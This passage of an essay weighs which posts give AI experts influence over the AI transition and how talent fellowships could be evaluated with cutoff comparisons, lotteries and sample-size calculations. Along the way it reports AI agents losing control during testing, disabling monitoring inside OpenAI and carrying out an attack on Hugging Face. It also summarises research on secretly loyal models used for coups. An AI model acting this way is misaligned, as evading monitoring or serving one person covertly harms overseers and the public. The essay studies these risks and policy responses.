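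OpenAI told NPR that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. But OpenAI had already dismissed Tomek Korbak, who was the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

The evaluators have plenty of expertise but little authority. They can tell the public about a danger, but the company decides how much the evaluators see. More skilled evaluators would not solve this problem, but a law guaranteeing them access might.

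### Lawyers and investors in Washington

On 29 September President Trump and executives from six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for advanced AI. The companies promised internal controls and outside checks, but the accord is voluntary. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its assessors. Even a voluntary promise may therefore have had some effect. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge, so the accord may have given OpenAI an easier standard to meet.

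Five days later Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton was a corporate lawyer who had run the US financial markets regulator, served as a federal prosecutor and become director of national intelligence in August. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026), he is neither an AI researcher nor a technology executive, though he had helped lead his law firm's cybersecurity practice. That experience is relevant to an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but much less relevant to questions about digital minds.

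His colleagues on the task force are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, and had 120 days to assess the risks and recommend what the government should do, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Their deadline is therefore about the start of February 2027.

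Clayton, who leads American AI policy in 2026, was in private business in 2024, so anyone trying then to train a future leader of AI policy would probably not have picked him. An expert is more likely to help draft his report, as Dean Ball drafted the AI Action Plan, than to get his job. Organisations that train officials could also offer new appointees a short course in their first weeks, instead of trying to predict who will be appointed.

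Experts also compete with business interests for influence. In June Trump signed an order asking for a month of access to advanced models before their release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). PPC Land (2026) cites a consultant's account that Trump delayed signing the longer version after objections from the industry and from the investor David Sacks, his former AI adviser. If that account is right, Sacks was able to help cut the review period by two-thirds even after leaving his post. He had Trump's trust, and Congress had not written the 90 days into law.

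In November the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, led by the attorney general or two of his deputies. Federal prosecutors should notify the task force, if it asks, when they open an AI investigation and before they bring charges or settle, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. A few senior lawyers could therefore influence which AI companies the federal government pursues. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says the task force also has a duty to advise on laws that promote AI without burdensome regulation. Expertise in prosecution will help someone get a post there more than expertise in alignment.

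### A lawsuit and a new Congress

California acted despite the federal government's light approach. On the day OpenAI announced its assessors, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company for public nuisance over the Hugging Face attack. He asked a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and surrender profits from the alleged misconduct.

The fines he requested are small. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations at $2,500 each, a defendant would owe $200,000, which OpenAI would hardly notice. An order to change how OpenAI trains models could matter far more. The judge would need to know whether such an order was workable, so a technical adviser to the state or an expert witness could have real influence without holding a powerful post.

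OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Bonta used some of the company's own disclosures against it, including its report that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring (Broadband Breakfast, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Researchers who wrote down what they found therefore helped an official they may never have met.

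The case also shows how slow the courts are. Four months passed between the attack and the lawsuit. By late November no court had ruled on whether OpenAI had broken the law, and a final judgment could take years.

Democrats also took control of Congress in that month's midterm elections, winning at least 54 Senate seats and 252 House seats with some races still undecided, according to Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*. Novak expected them to start investigations in January. Committee chairs will be able to demand documents from AI companies, but overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so the Democrats would need Republican votes. An adviser who knows which documents to ask for may therefore achieve more in 2027 than one who drafts an ambitious bill.

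### Will power gather at the top?

MacAskill and Moorhouse name politicians and the heads of AI companies as the people with the most power over the development of superintelligence. They also expect machine-learning researchers to lose their leverage once AI does their work. A walkout by half of a company's researchers halves its research output if people do all the research, but reduces it by only 5 per cent if AI does 90 per cent. A threat to resign like the one that brought Altman back in 2023 would then have almost no effect.

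This arithmetic assumes that the work left to humans is like the work that has been automated. If AI systems can run a thousand experiments but a person still has to choose which ones are worth running, the people who choose could stop the research by leaving. Automation would make most of their colleagues easier to replace, but it would give these few researchers more power until AI could also choose well.

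A 2025 Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a small group might seize power. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them. Someone inside a company could secretly train a model to serve one person, and the loyalty could spread as that model helped build later ones. Or a few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup or break into military computers.

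If that is the main danger, the most valuable posts are those whose holders can prevent secret changes or unequal access. These people include a company's security staff, those who write the rules for its models, the officials who buy military AI and the evaluators who inspect training data. A rule that a model must refuse to help anyone seize power could provide some of the protection that reluctant soldiers provide now.

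Such posts help only if the people in them look for the right risks. Apollo is checking whether OpenAI's models might covertly work against their developers' intentions. A model secretly loyal to the developer's chief executive might pass that test. An evaluator who had studied coups would be more likely to notice this gap than one who had studied only alignment, which is a good reason to train people in post-AGI challenges too.

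### Or will ordinary institutions keep it?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who call AI a "normal technology", think its effects will come slowly. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, distinguishes better models from the products built on them, the first use of those products and the reorganisation of work around them. He thinks the reorganisation takes decades. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric generators gained little at first. Redesigning factories around electricity took about 40 years and also required new labour laws and new ways of training and hiring workers.

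His research on AI agents suggests one reason for delay. Over about two years, leading models became much more accurate, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that succeeds 70 per cent of the time is useful if it always succeeds at the same tasks, but much less so if any task might fail without warning.

Narayanan also denies that an AI that can build its own successor would automatically become superintelligent. A model might improve at tasks that a computer can check, such as running faster, without matching human creativity. It could propose a cancer drug, but doctors would still need years of trials to find out whether the drug worked.

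If he is right, a lot of power stays outside AI companies. Medical regulators decide when a hospital can use an AI diagnosis, courts decide who pays when an agent deletes a customer's records, and employers decide which jobs to change. Thousands of people hold such posts, and an AI expert could realistically get one. Each post affects only part of the transition, but their decisions add up over twenty years.

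The Hugging Face attack is a difficult case for using this view to judge who will hold power. The agents caused harm from inside OpenAI, before any hospital or factory had adopted them. Slow adoption gives outside institutions little control over what a company does with models it has not released. Narayanan could therefore be right about the economy even if a few executives make the most dangerous decisions. He allows that a future discontinuity could change his conclusions, and he takes seriously the companies racing to automate AI research.

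### Comparing the posts

The ratings below are rough judgements. A transition counts as fast if AI transforms research and government within a few years, and slow if this takes several decades.

| Post | Power in a fast transition | Power in a slow transition | Can an AI expert get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive of a leading AI company | Very high | High | Almost never |
| Board member of such a company | High, if colleagues agree | Medium | Rarely |
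| Company safety lead | High while executives listen | Medium | Yes, with experience |
| Author of model rules | High | Medium | Yes, but there are few jobs |
| Head of state | Very high | High | Almost never |
| Adviser to a head of state | High, if trusted | Medium | Occasionally |
| Regulator or government tester | Medium | High | Yes |
| Outside evaluator | Medium | Medium | Yes |
| Legislator | Low | High | Rarely, but staff posts are open |
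| Judge or attorney general | Low | High | Only a lawyer, but both use technical advice |

Chief executives and heads of state rate highest for power in both fast and slow transitions, but hardly anyone can plan to become one. Company safety leads and people who write model rules offer the best combination of power and attainability in a fast transition, because their expertise helps them get the job and they work close to the decisions. However, executives can ignore, move or dismiss them. Regulators do better in a slow transition, when legislators have time to give them powers and courts have time to enforce their orders.

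The ratings could change quickly. If Congress required an outside evaluator's approval before each release, evaluators would have more power than most safety leads. If a government took over the leading AI companies, their boards would matter less and defence officials would matter more.

### When to spread people across posts

Suppose a funder can place ten experts, and five kinds of post are equally likely to be the decisive one. Each expert in the right kind of post has an independent 30 per cent chance of improving the decision. If the funder puts all ten into one kind of post, the chance of an improvement is about 19 per cent, because four times out of five they are all in the wrong place. If it puts two into each kind, the chance is 51 per cent. Putting everyone in one kind of post would beat an even spread only if the funder were more than about 52 per cent sure that this kind would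 be decisive.

These figures are invented, but the real advantage of spreading people out is probably larger. Ten experts in one office are not independent, because one hostile director could ignore or dismiss them all. People in different posts can also help one another. An evaluator who finds a dangerous flaw may need a regulator who understands her report, and a company researcher's published findings may help a state lawyer bring a case.

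Concentrating people in one institution works better than spreading them out when one person cannot achieve anything alone. Four of OpenAI's six board members had to agree to dismiss Altman, so one expert on each of four company boards might have lost every vote. Concentration also makes sense when an important opportunity is near and will be brief. Clayton's report is due in early 2027, so an extra drafter in his office in December 2026 could be more useful than several new evaluators whose access depended on OpenAI.

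Only a funder or a large programme can spread people in this way, since each person usually holds one post at a time. An individual can learn skills that several employers need. Someone who can test models, for example, might work for an evaluator, a government institute or a company. But moving between them may be difficult. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists rules for assessors on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, and Christiano had to withdraw from part of his government work when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Checking such rules before taking a first job can help someone who wants to move between employers later.

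## How the effect of training and placing people could be measured

A funder that spreads experts across several kinds of post assumes that its programmes help people reach those posts. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, looked for evidence of this in material published by 17 programmes, including Horizon's, for *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). None had compared its fellows with similar people who did not take part, and none had decided before a cohort began which outcomes to count. Only two gave the response rate for the surveys behind their claims. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving had investigated his programme in detail several times, but it has not published the results.

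### Where former fellows work

MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. It warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, so it treats the results as an upper bound on its impact. Of the 106 respondents whose cohort it could identify, about 64 per cent had published something since the fellowship. The job figures are hard to use because they list all 18 respondents from the latest cohort as working at leading AI companies and 94 per cent of the same people as working at AI safety organisations. Either the categories overlap or the answers were miscoded.

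The survey also asked how MATS had helped. Better research or technical skills got the most mentions (32). But a stronger CV (30), professional contacts (24) and a mentor's reference (21) together got more than twice as many, which fits Dafoe's view that screening and networks are a large part of what such programmes provide.

An earlier survey, from 2024, received replies from 46 per cent of alumni. Of those, 78 per cent thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if all non-respondents would have disagreed, to 90 per cent, if they would all have agreed. The 78 per cent also includes people who answered only "possibly", which is a weak claim. Thirty per cent said they would have taken part without a stipend, and Thomas-Walters points out that people that keen might have entered the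 field anyway.

BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on AI safety, avoided most of the non-response problem by looking its students up. Its *2022 AI alignment course impact* covers the 342 people accepted from 450 applicants. When they applied, 18 of them (5 per cent) worked on AI safety. By early 2024, 123 did (36 per cent, though BlueDot gives 37). Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted such a career. BlueDot believes that most of the other 20 would not be in the field without the course. At about £440 a student, the course cost about £150,000, or £7,500 for each of those 20 people. If BlueDot were wrong about half of them, the figure would be £15,000, which would still be cheap.

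The field was also growing, so people who wanted a job in it had better chances whichever course they took. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field had the equivalent of 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. BlueDot could measure how much this growth mattered by looking up what happened to the 108 applicants it turned down.

The same estimate casts doubt on a later figure from 80,000 Hours, that nearly 1,000 of BlueDot's 7,000 students now have full-time jobs in AI safety. That is almost as many people as the entire field had in 2025, so either the field has grown very fast since then or the two counts define an AI safety job differently.

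The widest survey of careers is Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which examined the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes, including MATS and GovAI. Clay estimated, quickly and partly by eye, that about 80 per cent of alumni still worked in AI safety. He also estimated that 4.5 per cent, or around 30 people, worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams. Both figures may make the programmes look more successful than they were, because people who have left the field have less reason to mention an AI safety fellowship on LinkedIn. Adding up the programmes' successes would also count some people more than once, since 139 of the 647 had done at least one other fellowship.

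Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey had 329 respondents, who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Asya Bergal, who works on its grants for training and recruitment, describes the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. When asked for the four main influences on their careers, 60 per cent of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding. Respondents named university groups most often, at 25 per cent, while 11 per cent named Yudkowsky's writing and 2 per cent named MATS. This survey also selected for success, since it could not reach people who had attended the same programmes and then left, or whom a bad university group had put off.

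One of the careers Bergal describes shows how hard it is to divide the credit. Somebody gave Marius Hobbhahn *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He took a master's degree and began a PhD to prepare for AI safety work, got a grant in 2022, did MATS in 2023, and then founded Apollo Research. He says Apollo would not exist without MATS. That may well be true, but Apollo might also not exist if nobody had given him the book.

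These figures don't measure counterfactual impact. Nobody knows how many of the same people would have reached the same jobs anyway, and the figures don't show whether the employers would otherwise have hired somebody just as good. Thomas-Walters found that only 80,000 Hours had come close to answering the second question. It had counted 15 cases in which an employer hired someone 80,000 Hours suggested whom the employer was not otherwise considering.

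### Comparing people on either side of a cut-off

Many programmes score their applicants, and Thomas-Walters proposes using those scores in a regression discontinuity design. It works like this:

1. Find the score that separated the applicants who got in from those who did not.
2. Choose an outcome and a date, such as full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the decision.
3. Look up everyone who scored close to the line, on both sides.
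4. Allow for the general tendency of higher scorers to do better, and measure any sudden jump at the line.

If a fellowship's cutoff score is 70, applicants who scored 71 are hardly better than those who scored 69. If the applicants who scored 71 do much better later, the fellowship is the most likely reason.

Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, used this method to study everyone who applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for one of these grants between 1980 and 2000. A grant led to about one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 20 per cent. The gain is modest, and it counts only papers, which advocates of training people consider the smaller part of the benefit.

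The best figures on careers come from *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2018). The study followed 14,276 people who applied for the same fellowships from 1996 to 2008, and compared winners with losers whose applications looked very similar. According to NBER Digest's *Postdoctoral Fellowships and Career Choice in Science* (2018), winning made people 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points more likely to stay in NIH-funded research and 4.6 to 6.1 points more likely to win the main grant for independent researchers. NIH officials can depart from the reviewers' ranking, so the winners may have had strengths that the officials saw but the data did not record.

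Cut-offs can also help identify which part of a programme works. Juanita Gonzalez-Uribe and Michael Leatherbee found that money and office space from a Chilean start-up programme made no measurable difference to new companies, but the same support combined with coaching did. A fellowship could make a similar comparison by giving some applicants a stipend without the training.

The method can be hard to apply, as MATS shows. In summer 2026, MATS used a score to select roughly 600 of about 2,200 applicants for the last stage, where mentors chose about 120 (MATS 2026). Scoring just above the cutoff therefore gave an applicant only a chance of a place, and MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* describes people who got past the cutoff by other routes, such as a coding test. The score also did little to determine whom mentors wanted. Among candidates for technical research at the last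 stage, mentors wanted 19 per cent of the lowest-scoring tenth, 2 per cent of the fourth tenth and 38 per cent of the highest (MATS, *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?*). It would be better to compare the last person each mentor accepted with the first on that mentor's waiting list. MATS put about 63 people on waiting lists in 2026.

### Following the people who just missed

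A programme without usable scores can still compare the later careers of its participants with those of the finalists it rejected. Pierre Azoulay, Wesley Greenblatt and Misty Heggeness studied 3,075 medical graduates who applied to train in research at the NIH between 1965 and 1975, when the training was also a way to avoid the Vietnam draft. They compared those who attended with those who passed the first screening but did not get in. The trainees were about twice as likely to take research-focused jobs afterwards, and many later held leading positions in American academic medicine. This is probably the most encouraging precedent for placement programmes, though the NIH chose the people it thought best, and statistical adjustment cannot fully account for that.

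Comparing accepted and rejected applicants may also overstate a programme's benefit, because rejection itself may do harm. Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt studied early-career grants in the Netherlands and found that narrow winners received more than twice as much research money over the next eight years as narrow losers, partly because the losers applied for less. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* reports that the organisers of a student fellowship at Yale knew of only about three rejected applicants who later became involved in their group, and all three had reapplied and completed the fellowship. Either the fellowship was nearly indispensable for becoming involved, or rejection drove people away.

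People who reapply create the opposite error, making the effect look smaller than it is. Some people apply to MATS more than once, and MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* compares them with newcomers. If a quarter of the rejected finalists get in a year later and benefit as much as everyone else, comparing the original groups will show only about three-quarters of the effect. Moving the late entrants into the accepted group would be worse, because they are the most persistent of the rejected finalists.

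### Drawing lots

A lottery keeps hidden differences between applicants from biasing the estimate of a programme's effect. Staff accept the applicants they are sure about, reject those who are clearly unsuitable, and draw lots for the remaining places among people they cannot confidently rank. Because chance alone decides who in this last group gets a place, any large later difference between winners and losers is probably due to the programme or to the disappointment of losing.

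Kidd objects that MATS depends on volunteer mentors, who would accept only fellows they had chosen. He also thinks that AGI is probably only a few years away, so every cohort matters, and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. The objection about mentors is strong for MATS but weaker for a policy fellowship, where a lottery could decide who enters the training and host offices could still choose among the trainees.

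The more accurately staff can pick the best people, the more a programme would lose by choosing participants by lottery. In three MATS cohorts, application data explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings. Thomas-Walters also cites a senior researcher who looked back at his first impressions of 60 junior colleagues. He had initially rated the two who turned out strongest "somewhat above average" and "below average".

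Someone who has rated hundreds of applicants for ML4Good, which runs AI safety courses, says that in his experience the top three participants in a group of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 together, and those who barely got in are never among the best. If so, a lottery among applicants near the admission cutoff would miss most of the programme's effect. Thomas-Walters answers that the top participants are also the people most likely to succeed without help. Neither has data on what these people would have done without the course, and programmes are unlikely to turn some of them away to find out.

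Even a perfect lottery can exaggerate a programme's benefit when winners and losers compete for the same jobs. Suppose 70 finalists compete for 50 jobs, and 35 of them win a fellowship. The fellows get 30 of the jobs and the losers get 20, so the programme seems to have raised the chance of getting a job from 57 to 86 per cent. Yet without the programme, 50 of the same 70 people would still have filled those jobs. The NIH studies may have this problem too, since winners and losers later competed for the same research grants. One remedy is to ask each employer, soon after it hires a fellow, whom it would have hired instead.

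### Starting from decisions and from forecasts

All these methods start with the trainees and wait for results. An evaluator can instead start with a decision, such as a new rule on testing AI models, and work backwards. She identifies who drafted the text, compares successive versions to see what each person changed, and asks their opponents as well as their allies what would have happened without them. Agrawala identified Sundararaman this way when he traced the origins of the IPCC.

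The method can find an official whose job title wouldn't appear in a list of senior posts. But it will exaggerate the influence of trained people if the evaluator picks decisions because she has heard that a fellow was involved. Somebody who doesn't know where the fellows work should choose the decisions and include some that went badly.

The easiest method is to record forecasts. Before a programme announces its choices, staff could write down two probabilities for every finalist: the chance that she will be working on AI policy in 18 months if she gets in, and the chance if she does not. Staff can later check whichever forecast matches the admission decision. If they gave the rejected finalists a 30 per cent chance on average and 60 per cent of them are working in the field anyway, they have greatly overestimated how much people need the programme. This method requires no lottery or other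 change to admissions. It still leaves some doubt about the people who got in, because staff might be right about the rejected finalists but wrong about what the admitted ones would have done without the programme.

### How many people a test needs

Let *p*₁ be the share of people who reach some outcome without the programme and *p*₂ the share who reach it with the programme. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly

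*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices. The study should have only a 5 per cent chance of reporting an effect if the programme does nothing, and an 80 per cent chance, called its power, of detecting the effect if it is real. The percentages in the table are invented.

| Outcome | Without the programme | With it | People needed in each group |
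|---|---|---|---|
| Works in policy | 60% | 90% | 29 |
| Works in policy | 60% | 75% | 150 |
| Works in policy | 60% | 66% | About 1,010 |
| Middle-ranking post | 10% | 20% | 197 |
| Senior post | 1% | 2% | About 2,320 |

Horizon was adding 35 fellows in 2026. If it followed them and 35 similar finalists, it would have slightly more than enough people to detect a rise from 60 to 90 per cent, but that would be a very large effect. A study of this size would detect a gain of six percentage points, close to what the NIH fellowships achieved, only about 8 per cent of the time. Failing to find an effect in a small study is therefore weak evidence that a programme doesn't work.

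Senior posts are far harder to study because so few people reach them. A study needs roughly 69 senior appointments to tell a doubling from luck, which means following 2,320 people in each of two groups. About 23 would reach a senior post without the programme and 46 with it. With 35 people in each group, there is a 49 per cent chance that no fellow reaches a senior post even if the programme doubles the odds.

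At its 2026 rate, Horizon would need 66 years to train 2,320 fellows, enough for one of the two groups. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate that all programmes together would train about 2,000 research fellows and 300 others in 2026. That is about enough for one group, but most of them are heading for research, not government. Evaluators would also have to find as many comparable people who missed out on the training, then wait ten years or more. Even if a programme tripled the chance of a senior post from 1 to 3 per cent, each group would need about 770 people.

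Programmes can therefore test whether they place people, but they cannot directly test whether they produce more of the rare senior figures on whom much of the case for training depends. Measuring whether people reach middle-ranking posts is a reasonable compromise, since several programmes could pool their participants to get a large enough sample.

### A test that could fail

Suppose the main policy fellowships held a joint lottery for applicants in 2027, 2028 and 2029. Each year they would name 140 finalists whom they could not confidently rank and draw lots for 70 places. If they continued to train about 300 people a year, they could still fill more than three-quarters of their places however they liked. After three years, 210 finalists would have won a place in the lottery and the same number would have lost.

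Before the first draw, the programmes would publish their definitions and planned analysis. Finalists would consent to the study when they applied. People who did not know who had won would then look up each finalist's job in public records rather than rely on surveys. Finalists who lost the draw could apply again, but the study would count them as losers throughout.

| Evidence | Date | Result that would count against the programmes |
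|---|---|---|
| Full-time work on AI policy 18 months after each draw | Mid-2031 | The data rule out a gain of 15 percentage points |
| A post drafting AI rules or briefing those who decide, five years after each draw | End of 2034 | The data rule out a gain of 10 points |
| Employers' answers when they hire a winner | Mid-2031 | Four in five had an equally good candidate |
| Fifty decisions on AI made from 2027 to 2031, which an outside panel chooses without knowing where fellows work | End of 2032 | No graduate of any of the programmes shaped any of them |

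The data rule out a gain of a given size if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval lies below it. If 60 per cent of unsuccessful applicants work in policy and the fellowships have no effect, the first comparison has about an 88 per cent chance of ruling out a 15-percentage-point gain. If the fellowships add 15 points, it has about a 91 per cent chance of detecting an effect. If 10 per cent of unsuccessful applicants reach such posts and the programmes have no effect, the second comparison has about a 93 per cent chance of showing that the programmes don't work.

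Only the last row concerns rare but important influence. If graduates shaped one decision in ten, and the decisions were independent, the chance of finding none among fifty would be about 0.5 per cent. Finding none would therefore be hard to reconcile with that level of influence, though finding several would not prove that the graduates had made a difference. The director would have agreed beforehand on a date after which she could no longer explain a lack of influence by saying that her graduates were still junior.

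Results in 2031 will be too late for anyone who expects the decisive years to come before then. Results from the first cohort would be available by mid-2029, but with 70 people in each group, the comparison could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 60 to 81 per cent.

A study of past applicants could be ready within months, because programmes already have the names, and often the scores, of finalists they rejected in 2023 and 2024, and most of those people's jobs are public. Thomas-Walters notes that a programme would need fresh consent from these finalists or a documented legal basis for using their data. The programme should also announce the study before looking anyone up, so that it can't run the comparison privately and publish the result only if it is flattering.
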